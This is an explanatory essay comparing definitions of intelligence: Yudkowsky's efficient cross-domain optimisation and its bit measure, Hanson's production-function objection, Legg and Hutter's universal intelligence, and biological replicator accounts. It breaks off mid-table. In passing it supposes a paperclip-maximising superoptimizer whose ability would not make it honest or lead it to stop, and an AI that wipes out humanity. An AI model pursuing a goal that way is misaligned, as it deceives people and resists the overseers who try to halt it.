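# Intelligence as Cross-Domain Optimisation Power, and Accounts of Intelligence as Emerging from Self-Replicating Systems

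## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence, in most scientific usage, is the capacity to learn, solve problems and reach goals in circumstances that nobody could fully anticipate. The psychologists, biologists and computer scientists who study it have never settled on one definition. In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation, which means steering the future towards preferred outcomes, across many kinds of problem, using few resources. Rival accounts start from biology and tie intelligence to systems that copy themselves and have to survive scarcity, damage and competition. Some proponents of these accounts doubt that anything else could be intelligent. The two sides disagree partly about what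 the word should mean and partly about matters of fact.

### Agents, goals and domains

Both sides use the terms agent, environment and goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) mention a cat that has learnt to hide when it hears the word "vet". The cat is an agent because it perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its environment is whatever it can perceive or affect, including the house, the carrier and its owner. Its goal is to stay out of the carrier. Legg and Hutter concede that something might be intelligent without a goal, but nobody could then observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference.

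A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. Most drivers, for example, prefer a car with working air conditioning to the same car without it, and prefer either to a heap of parts. Far more outcomes rank low than high. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, where nearly all of the thousands of ways to reassemble the air conditioner's parts produce a worse car. The ranking also must not be circular. In some populations, gene variant A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and Yudkowsky denies that a process that cycles through these variants is optimising anything.

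A domain is a kind of problem with its own rules and skills. Poker and bridge are different domains, and Kendall (2014), in *How to teach Deep Blue to play poker and deliver groceries*, remarks that the computers that play poker cannot play bridge. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of judgement (a casual player might call both games "cards"), which makes domains harder to count.

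### Reporting a meaning and proposing one

What makes a definition good depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which report how people use a word and are wrong if they don't fit that use, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier use. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, it makes no sense to object that some raimexes are irrational.

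Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, lies between these. It keeps the central uses of an existing word and stipulates the rest, so that the word serves some purpose better. Astronomers did this with "planet". Their new definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as much clearer than the old usage while incorporating key aspects of it. To refute an explication, one has to show that it serves its purpose badly or drops a use that mattered; an odd result in a borderline case is not enough.

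Yudkowsky's definition is best read as an explication. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* presents it as an admittedly imprecise working definition and defends it as useful. The argument is that people care mostly about whether an AI will perform well enough to replace human workers or improve itself, and much less about whether it has some particular internal feature. The biological accounts are harder to classify because they combine a proposed meaning for the word with claims about history and about what is possible.

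### Seventy definitions and a common core

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) list 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems.

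Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across definitions of intelligence. Intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition leaves out learning, reasoning and understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to achieving goals, and there might be other means that humans lack.

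*Universal Intelligence* begins with ten definitions that, in Legg and Hutter's view, take a similar perspective, and only afterwards turns to those that fit less well, so the agreement is partly of their own making. They dismiss Terman's definition because it merely moves the problem to defining abstract thought. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" is harder for them to assess. A child learns faster than an adult but can do less, so which of the two is more intelligent depends on whether one counts present ability or the speed of learning. Legg and Hutter lean towards learning. They argue that solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, while an agent with unlimited time could solve it by trying everything. They also accept that there is hardly an objective sense in which one definition is correct.

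Some definitions in the collection resemble the two later positions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, described intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. The psychologist Anne Anastasi described it as the abilities needed for survival and advancement within a culture, and Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, as "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Most of the definitions don't mention survival, though, and Anastasi's is about people succeeding in a society rather than organisms leaving descendants.

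### Yudkowsky's criteria

Yudkowsky (2008) was more critical of the same list. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he dismissed the dictionary and psychological definitions as black boxes with human parts inside. He found anything close to his own view only among the AI researchers' definitions. He then set out what he thought a good definition has to achieve.

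Yudkowsky bases three of his criteria on an analogy with flight. First, a definition should separate function from form. The Turing test does not, because a machine passes it if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Similarly, a perfect copy of a bird would fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone design an aeroplane. Second, a definition should be quantitative, because an engineer needs to calculate lift, and noting whether the machine left the ground is not enough. Third, it should not be parochial to humans, as IQ tests are. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers scoring their aircraft on a test standardised on the average pigeon. MIRI makes the same demand by quoting the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition to cover the range from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated possible computer.

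Two more criteria concern preferences. Yudkowsky wants to compare minds that want different things, so he cannot measure intelligence by the average utility of the outcomes a mind achieves. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome, but *a·u + b* represents exactly the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, a score of 40 becomes 203, although the mind has done nothing better. He also wants to recognise intelligence by observation, without assuming at the outset what a system wants or that it wants anything. But if observers can choose the preferences after seeing the result, they can make any result look like a success. They could say, for example, that a lottery wanted exactly the numbers that came up. He therefore gives complicated preferences a very low prior probability and simple preferences a higher one.

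A good definition should not penalise creative shortcuts either. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is cheating in chess, but real situations seldom have such rules, so the equivalent move may be the clever one. Yudkowsky also wanted an operational test, but gives it up because it conflicts with allowing shortcuts and with comparing minds that have different preferences. He compares the resulting ideal to exact Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities strictly by the rules of probability), which nobody can carry out on real problems but which still guides practical methods. Finally, the definition has to agree with the clear cases. It should give a very high score to something that can enclose a star in solar collectors, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

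These criteria are reasonable, but they are not neutral between the rival accounts. Separating function from form seems to count against any view on which an intelligent thing has to be alive. A defender of such a view can answer that keeping oneself in existence is a function, which a machine could in principle perform. The two criteria about preferences are less neutral, because they presuppose that intelligence consists in serving preferences, whatever they are.

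### Whether more evidence would settle the matter

After the IBM chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to assure the public that it was not actually intelligent. They did not dispute the result of the match. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that disputes over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, are of the same kind, and that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end them.

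The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested" concepts, mainly from politics, art and morality. Competent speakers go on disagreeing about these concepts because people use the words to praise as well as describe. "Intelligence" is similar in some ways. It is a term of approval, it has many components, new cases can change it, and rival parties use it knowing that others dispute it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the rivals recognise a common exemplar, and relies only on the prediction that evidence about capabilities will not settle the dispute on its own.

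Recent definitions of AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind grades the depth and breadth of a system's performance, a group of 33 authors compares its cognitive profile with that of a well-educated adult, and the AI researcher François Chollet asks how efficiently it acquires new skills. Many such definitions look like descriptions but are stipulations with hidden parameters. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and how much help. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applied six positions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the performance-based definition supported the claim. Three others did not, the economic one was indeterminate without evidence of machines replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The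 paper acknowledges that one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Newer systems could also change individual verdicts. But the split does not depend much on the scoring, because definitions that measure different quantities can give different verdicts on any system that is strong in one and weak in another.

Once people fix a definition, evidence can still show whether a system meets it. MIRI observes that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without agreeing exactly what counted as one. Yudkowsky is willing to give up the word "intelligence" if necessary. In *Optimization* he argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would have done so whether or not anybody considered it "really" intelligent, and that the power to steer outcomes is what matters for questions of harm and benefit.

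### Emergence and three biological claims

The biological accounts often describe intelligence as emerging from simpler systems. A property is emergent if a whole has it and its parts do not. Emergence is weak if the property follows from the parts and their interactions. For example, a gas has a pressure although no single molecule does. Shalizi's *Emergent Properties* treats pressure as an example of the harmless sense of the word. Emergence is strong if the property supposedly does not follow from the parts and their interactions. By C. D. Broad's classic 1925 criterion, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, nobody could deduce the whole's characteristic properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. A biological account of intelligence needs only the weak sense, but its proponents have to explain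 which interactions produce intelligence and how.

A self-replicating system, or replicator, is anything that brings about copies of itself that inherit its variations. Stress is any condition that threatens a replicator's survival or copying, such as scarcity, damage, competition or a changing environment. The origin claim is that intelligence arose in replicators under stress. The requirement claim is that only a system that must maintain or replicate itself can be intelligent. The identity claim is that intelligence is skill at surviving and replicating under stress.

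The origin claim is about history, so no choice of definition could make it true. Yudkowsky accepts it for our own species in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, where he describes human beings as optimisers that natural selection shaped over millions of years. The requirement claim resembles a chemist's account of gold, which rests on studying the metal rather than the word. Only the identity claim competes with efficient cross-domain optimisation as an explication of intelligence. One can therefore accept the origin claim and reject the other two, just as one can believe that powered flight began with insects and accept that aeroplanes fly too.

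### Six test cases

Anyone who holds one of these positions has to decide how to treat six awkward cases. Deep Blue is the clearest example of great ability in a single domain. It beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, but Kendall points out that it could not have played checkers even at a beginner's level. LessWrong's *Intelligence*, a wiki article based on Yudkowsky's definition, rates Kasparov as more intelligent because he would have won in almost any other relevant domain. Deep Blue was inefficient even at chess by later standards. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better with much less computing power.

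A beaver builds dams but did not work out from scratch how to build them, and Yudkowsky notes that it could not build a beehive, just as a bee could not build a dam. Natural selection has produced beavers, bees and every other living thing, a far wider range of designs than any nonhuman animal brain has managed. Yet it has no brain or foresight, and it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. It is also a process that happens to replicators, rather than a replicator itself.

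A bacterium maintains itself and multiplies quickly. In discussing how to test animals, Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They mean this as a warning about the measure, but a defender of the identity claim has to accept the result or explain why it doesn't follow. A virus also multiplies and evolves, but only by using the machinery of a cell it has infected, so it is an example of replication without self-maintenance.

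The last case is a current language-model agent. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser and a programming environment, so that it can take many steps towards a task a person has set. Such an agent can write software, search for information and draft a contract. It has no offspring in the biological sense, and it ordinarily does nothing to stay in existence, because the company that runs it pays for the electricity and keeps the copies.

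## Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky's definition applies to a language-model agent as readily as to a person, because it refers only to what a system brings about and the resources it uses. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls arriving at the underlying idea by comparing human intelligence, natural selection, and a device in a story he was writing, which fixed a future event and so made whatever had to lead up to it happen. Their mechanisms have almost nothing in common, but each confines the future to a small part of what was possible. Yudkowsky called any process that does this an optimisation process.

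The case for defining intelligence this way starts from prediction. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue cannot tell which moves it will make, but can be fairly sure of losing. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves either. If they had been able to, they would have been at least as good at chess as the machine. They could still predict that it would win, because they knew what it was aiming for and how well it searched. This prediction does not require deciding whether Deep Blue understands chess or is conscious.

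Steering also differs from brute force. In Yudkowsky's comparison, an asteroid could do far more damage than a tiger, but if people nudge the asteroid off course early enough, it stays off course. The tiger follows someone who runs, and if they climb a tree, it waits underneath. When two agents want different things, they compete over which future comes about, and mass, money and weapons matter to them only as means. A definition based on steering therefore identifies the property that makes an intelligent ally useful and an intelligent opponent dangerous.

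### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky explains how to put a number on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). First, list the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preference ordering. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, including that one, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would do as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimisation power in bits:

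optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

If the system achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes, it scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and −log₂(2/8) = 2. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0, since any random pick does at least as well as the worst. A system that hits a one-in-a-million target scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20.

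He uses a logarithm because the fractions are usually far too small to handle otherwise. It would take vastly more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. On this scale, each extra bit means the target is half as large. Bits from independent problems can also be added. A system that hits a one-in-eight target (3 bits) and an unrelated one-in-four target (2 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target (5 bits).

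Counting works when there are finitely many outcomes, all equally likely to occur without an optimiser. Otherwise, one uses the baseline distribution, which gives each outcome's probability with no optimiser at work, and adds up the probabilities of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the best two of the eight outcomes have a combined baseline probability of one half, achieving the second best scores 1 bit instead of 2. The score therefore depends on the baseline, and choosing one is among the main difficulties with this measure.

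The measure uses only a ranking, so multiplying or shifting somebody's utilities has no effect on it. It can also compare systems that want different things. A gardener who wants roses and a neighbour who wants vegetables may disagree about which garden is better, but both score 10 bits if each achieves a result that only one layout in 1,024 would match by their own standards. A high score does not mean that the result is the best available. Some arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's 10²⁹ or so atoms would make a faster, safer and more economical car, so in *Optimization* Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimised, though not optimal.

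A single outcome may also owe much to luck. Someone who wins a lottery with 14 million combinations on a single ticket has hit a target worth nearly 24 bits without any skill. Yudkowsky therefore judges the plan by the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. By this measure, buying the ticket scores poorly. The measure requires a utility function, because a ranking alone is not enough to average over uncertain outcomes, and a view about how likely each outcome is. An observer who knows less than the agent will underrate the agent's plans. If the plans keep turning out better, on average, than the observer expected, that is a sign that the observer is underrating them.

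The bits are related to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares what state the photon is in. Optimisation is possible because agents care about some features of the world and can move disorder into the rest. An agent whose preferences covered every particle equally, in no particular pattern, would have nowhere to move the disorder.

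People judge cleverness on a different scale from optimisation power. They treat solutions they find effortless as if they were probable, and give credit only for what goes beyond them, though a chimpanzee might find the same solutions very hard. Yudkowsky thinks this partly explains why people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since the programs still fell short of what any adult finds obvious. Credit also depends on one's point of view. Deep Blue's programmers solved their problem once, when they wrote the program, while the program had to search again in every game. Yudkowsky concludes that impressiveness is a more complicated notion than optimisation power, and should be defined in terms of optimisation power and facts about humans rather than the reverse.

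### Why success in one domain is not enough

Yudkowsky adds "cross-domain" to the definition because Deep Blue, the bee and the beaver each have optimisation power in one domain and little or none elsewhere. The wiki article *General intelligence*, which restates his point, contrasts them with a human who looks at a hive and a dam and imagines a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside, although evolution gave humans no instinct for such dams. The article also compares humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of our DNA and have brains a third the size, but learn a far narrower variety of things. It infers, for the sake of argument, that human brains have some central capability that chimpanzee brains lack.

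Breadth matters because opponents and circumstances do not stay within one domain. The tiger is good at tracking prey but has no defence against poisoned meat, because neither its instincts nor its learning prepared it for poison. A person with time to prepare can therefore beat it with little effort. Similarly, Kasparov could have stopped Deep Blue by knocking the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimisation compared with the hundreds of millions of positions Deep Blue examined each second, but Deep Blue could neither foresee it nor respond. A single bit of optimisation can decide a contest if it is applied where the narrower system cannot act, and a measure of optimisation within chess alone would miss this.

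Optimising across domains often means finding a new way to reach an existing goal. In a reply to a reader of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky compared candle-makers with engineers who drill miles underground for geothermal power. Both want to light homes, but the engineers use parts of the physical world that the candle-makers never suspected existed. A system that could only improve candles would eventually run out of improvements, however well it searched.

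In Yudkowsky's definition, "cross-domain" refers to breadth within the large but limited class of environments in which people operate, those with stable laws and processes that are not too complicated. It does not mean "in every conceivable domain". The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method of search or learning beats the others when averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to exploit. In a completely disordered universe, thinking would be useless. Yudkowsky gives no formula for breadth, however. The bits measure success over one set of outcomes, and neither of his posts on the measure contains a rule for counting the domains a system covers or weighting them.

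### The cost of a result

Measuring optimisation power alone would also give a high score to any process with enough time. One reader of *Optimization* noted that, if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Few people would call that intelligent. Yudkowsky mainly has in mind natural selection, which has to run every experiment for real. In his 2013 paper, he suggests that human engineers are more efficient because they can reason about whole classes of designs at once, but he treats this as a hypothesis about humans, not as part of the definition.

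When intelligence is defined as efficient optimisation, a system that needs twice the memory to reach a given result is less intelligent than one that doesn't. This reverses the common habit of counting resources in a system's favour. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. It reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about programmers who took pride in the number of lines they had written. Dijkstra thought they should regard those lines as spent.

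In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, since the rich and powerful also achieve things that would otherwise be improbable. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is efficiency, or how well an agent uses the resources it has. The richer of two equally intelligent opponents will usually win, and raw optimisation power is then the right measure of their impact. Ordinary usage is less strict about efficiency. A mathematician who spends seven years on a proof that defeated everyone else does not seem less intelligent for taking so long, but that is probably because people assume the others could have had seven years too.

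### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky first proposed measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson replied that this makes little sense, even if one accepts bits as the measure of output, and that Yudkowsky needed a production function. Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs. The number of loaves a bakery makes depends on its flour, ovens and bakers, and the partial derivative with respect to bakers is the number of extra loaves from a little more baking labour, with everything else fixed. For a mind, the output would be its performance on a particular task, and the inputs would include computing time, memory, data and features of its design. Such a function need not assume that twice the resources produce twice the result.

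Yudkowsky's reply, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, gives an example of how misleading the ratio can be. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps in a computer). Another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same preferences. Both have a ratio of 40 bits per trillion operations. But a random pick would match the first result about once in 2⁴⁰ tries, or 1.1 trillion, and the second about once in 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 million billion billion. The second result is 2⁴⁰ times rarer, though it took only twice the computation.

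The two minds can be compared with blind guessing, in which the best of *n* random guesses scores about log₂ *n* bits. If a guess took one operation, a trillion guesses would yield about 40 bits and two trillion about 41. The first mind would have done no better than guessing, while the second would have beaten it by 39 bits. This comparison underrates the first mind, because generating and checking a real guess takes many operations. Dividing bits by operations also gives trivial systems high scores. A thermostat that gained 1 bit from ten operations would have a ratio 2.5 billion times higher than either mind's.

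Yudkowsky accepted that the two minds might not be equally well designed, and guessed that the second was better. He called division "a very naive method" and said he had included it only to have some measure of efficiency. He doubted that Hanson's alternative, a partial derivative, was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources, since it too is a division, of extra output by extra resources.

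Yudkowsky's larger worry was that the inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to count in units. Flour and steel are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another, so it makes sense to divide by them. Computing cycles are fungible too, but what a mind produces with them mostly isn't. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it is unclear how many units of anything went in or came out. Economists handle this problem by using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the problem to whoever sets the prices, such as hedge funds, and if they judge value foolishly, the prices will be wrong. One also couldn't use an economy's own prices to measure its intelligence, because a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

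He considered a way to do without a market. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a well-organised AI should allocate its resources so that shifting a little computing time from one task to another would not increase expected utility. Expected utility would then serve as a kind of internal currency. But this helps only if an observer already knows that the mind is well organised. Otherwise, if the mind prefers two units of processing power to one of memory, the observer cannot tell whether the memory is really worth less or the mind is wasting it.

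Yudkowsky therefore fell back on a weaker claim to avoid ranking natural selection alongside human engineers. He argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce designs far superior to anything in biology. This compares performance on equal resources, and it gives an order without any numbers. He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking.

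The two minds in his example may be such a pair. A reader pointed out that nobody knows how either would have done with the other's resources. If the second mind could get 60 bits from a trillion operations, it would beat the first on that budget. If it could get only 30, and the first mind could not exceed 50 even with two trillion, each would win on one budget and neither would be more intelligent outright. Differences between domains create more such pairs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating intelligence as a single line along which AI advances. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, a profile they call "strange intelligence".

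Hanson was right about division, and a curve of results against resources describes efficiency better than any single ratio. But his production function still needs a unit of output, which the bit count could supply. Yudkowsky's objections to prices don't apply to such a curve for computing time alone. By accepting it, he would give up the hope of a single figure for every mind. This is a real loss, since he wanted a quantitative definition, but he could still say that one system is more intelligent than another when it does at least as well everywhere on the same budget and better somewhere.

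### Recognising an optimiser from its effects

So far the preference ordering has been given. With an animal, an alien machine or an unfamiliar program an observer has to infer it, along with the existence of an optimiser in the first place. Yudkowsky's test is whether the assumption of an optimiser shortens the description of what happens. It comes from the Minimum Message Length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor on which the best hypothesis is the one that allows the shortest complete message about the evidence, counting the length of the hypothesis itself. For an optimiser the condition is:

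length(goal) + length(power) + length(events, given both) < length(events alone)

Suppose a program plays 100 games against opponents who would beat a random rival about half the time, and wins 99 of them. Recording each result separately takes 100 bits. Let the statement "it is trying to win and succeeds 99 per cent of the time" cost 20 bits. Given that statement, each win takes only about 0.014 bits to record and the one loss about 6.6, which makes about 8 bits in all. The full message is now 28 bits long instead of 100. (The 20 bits are an invented figure, but the conclusion would survive a much larger one.)

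A random-looking string of 30 coin flips fails the same test. Recording the string takes 30 bits, and claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string saves nothing, because specifying the goal also takes 30 bits. Yudkowsky describes the calculation as a business transaction. The observer uses some of the evidence to establish that an optimiser exists, some to work out its target and some to estimate its power. The remaining evidence has to make up for this by fitting what these assumptions predict, and any surplus is "epistemic profit".

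In principle, an observer could still invent a goal to fit any behaviour, as with the lottery numbers. In the discussion of *Optimization*, Hanson found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky explained that most optimisers keep the same preferences for much longer than anybody observes them, so an observer can infer the goal from early behaviour and test it against later behaviour. Optimisers of the same class, such as humans, also tend to want similar things, which helps the observer infer the goal of any one of them.

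Compression is still not enough, because a simpler explanation may compress the behaviour equally well. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. Talk of goals becomes useful when an observer can predict where a system will end up, even after disturbances that make its next steps unpredictable. A friend driving a visitor to the airport in a foreign city may take unexpected turns or detour around a closed road, but the destination remains predictable. Predicting where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, normally requires working through the collisions. The test depends on the observer, because a mind that could calculate a human brain's behaviour directly, as engineers calculate the motion of gears, might not need to refer to human goals.

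Yudkowsky also treats the bit score as evidence, saying that an outcome that would be very surprising without optimisation is strong evidence for an optimiser. A reader objected that this repeats a familiar mistake in statistics. A 10-bit outcome belongs to a class of results that would occur by chance only once in 1,024 cases. But if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, the 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser. The objection is correct about the raw score, because one has to compare how probable the actual event is with and without an optimiser. The message-length test makes that comparison, so it is safer.

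When Yudkowsky presents these ideas to popular audiences, somebody usually says that they sound like the creationist claim that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. He agrees that they wouldn't, but creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps the rare useful mutations and accumulates complexity over billions of years. We can infer an optimisation process from an improbable result, but not whether that process has a mind.

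An observer may even detect optimisation without finding out what it is for. Yudkowsky imagines explorers who find alien machinery in space, with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents without loss at high temperatures. The explorers may not know what the electricity does, but moving power is useful for many purposes, and the cables do it remarkably well.

### Later restatements

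In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm, two members of MIRI's circle, proposed replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimisation power" for some purposes. They observed that laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest. These associations vary between cultures, and Chinese respondents, for example, include modesty. Being good at achieving goals implies none of these traits. Yet the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had cited the lower crime rates of people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines might be more moral than humans. Muehlhauser and Helm called a machine far beyond human level a "superoptimizer". If such a machine aimed to make paperclips, it would be very good at making them, but its ability would not make it honest or lead it to stop.

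Their version covers goals and breadth but leaves out resource use, and in a footnote they call it incomplete. A companion chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon added resource use by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, a ratio that Yudkowsky had called naive four years earlier. Muehlhauser and Salamon reasoned that if two agents have the same optimisation power, the one that uses fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently. This argument supports only comparisons between agents of equal power, for which a partial ordering is enough.

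In 2013, Yudkowsky dropped the ratio and rebuilt the definition in three steps: steering towards preferred outcomes, doing so across domains, and doing so with less time and computation. Intelligence improves when a system hits a narrower target, hits its target more efficiently, or uses strategies that work in more domains, but he doesn't specify how much of one improvement makes up for a loss in another. His examples of narrow targets are more practical than before, and include an argument more likely to persuade a particular person and a chip design that performs more operations per second.

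Yudkowsky also became more cautious about what the definition is for, and regards efficient cross-domain optimisation as part of his own theory of intelligence. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. It would be presumptuous for early scientists asking why fire is hot to begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston. They do better to point at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks and offer phlogiston as part of the answer. He also doubted that the definition suited the topic of that paper, how fast an AI could improve itself, because the narrowness of a target does not correspond closely to anything in the historical record. There he was content to describe intelligence as the "smartish stuff" that comes out of brains and can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity.

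A 2025 forum post, *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, tries to describe what such optimisation involves from day to day. It adapts the investor Paul Graham's advice that company founders should be relentlessly resourceful. Relentlessness is the ability to keep trying after failing. Resourcefulness means seeking out many possible resources and using them in unusual ways, and creativity means seeing a situation afresh so that new classes of approach appear. The author agreed with readers that the post explains how the optimisation in the older definition works and doesn't compete with that definition. But the post does change the emphasis. Relentlessness raises the chance of eventual success by using more resources, so a system can gain optimisation power through persistence while becoming less efficient.

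The post's main claim is that difficult intellectual work does not always need these qualities. Its author thought the language models of the time relied on them very little and worked mostly by knowing a great deal and matching patterns. Some readers disagreed, replying that persistence is easy to add by running a model in a loop. One thought the real bottleneck was discernment, the ability to tell a promising attempt from a poor one. Yudkowsky's definition does not settle this, because it does not specify how a system finds its results.

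### Applying the definition to the test cases

The definition leaves two questions partly open when applied to a language-model agent. The first is whose preferences count, because the agent works towards a task that a person has set. The formula requires only some ordering of outcomes, which need not originate with the system, so the user's task can supply it. The second is which resources to count. A model may draft a contract with very little computation, but only after a training run that used an immense amount. The same problem arises for humans, whose quick answers depend on years of schooling and a long evolutionary history. Systems can be compared at equal resources, as Yudkowsky proposes, only after deciding how far back to count the resources each has used.

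The judgements below on Deep Blue, the beaver and natural selection are close to Yudkowsky's own. The other three apply his definition to cases he did not discuss in these posts.

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very powerful at chess and helpless elsewhere, so intelligent only in a narrow sense |
| Beaver | Effective in a few domains that evolution prepared it for, so slightly intelligent |
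| Natural selection | Powerful across many domains but so wasteful that its intelligence is close to zero |
| Bacterium | Steers its own growth and movement in a few fixed ways, so barely intelligent |
| Virus | Steers almost nothing itself, since selection did the optimising that shaped it |
| Language-model agent | Intelligent to the degree that it achieves rare results in many domains at low cost, whoever pays for its electricity |

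## Intelligence as success across environments and as efficient learning

Yudkowsky's definition lacks a formula for breadth and an agreed unit of efficiency. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition measures breadth by adding up an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet's definition measures efficiency by how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it starts with and the experience it receives.

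### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The reward defines the goal, so a tester can set any task by choosing what to reward, much as a trainer uses food to teach a dog a trick.

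Their measure, which they call universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
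- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns, even though such patterns sometimes fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who gives a player $10 for each "yes" but will shoot the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows.

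Suppose only three environments existed. The first rewards pressing the left button, the second rewards pressing a different button from last time, and the third rewards winning at chess. The program lengths below are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
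| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
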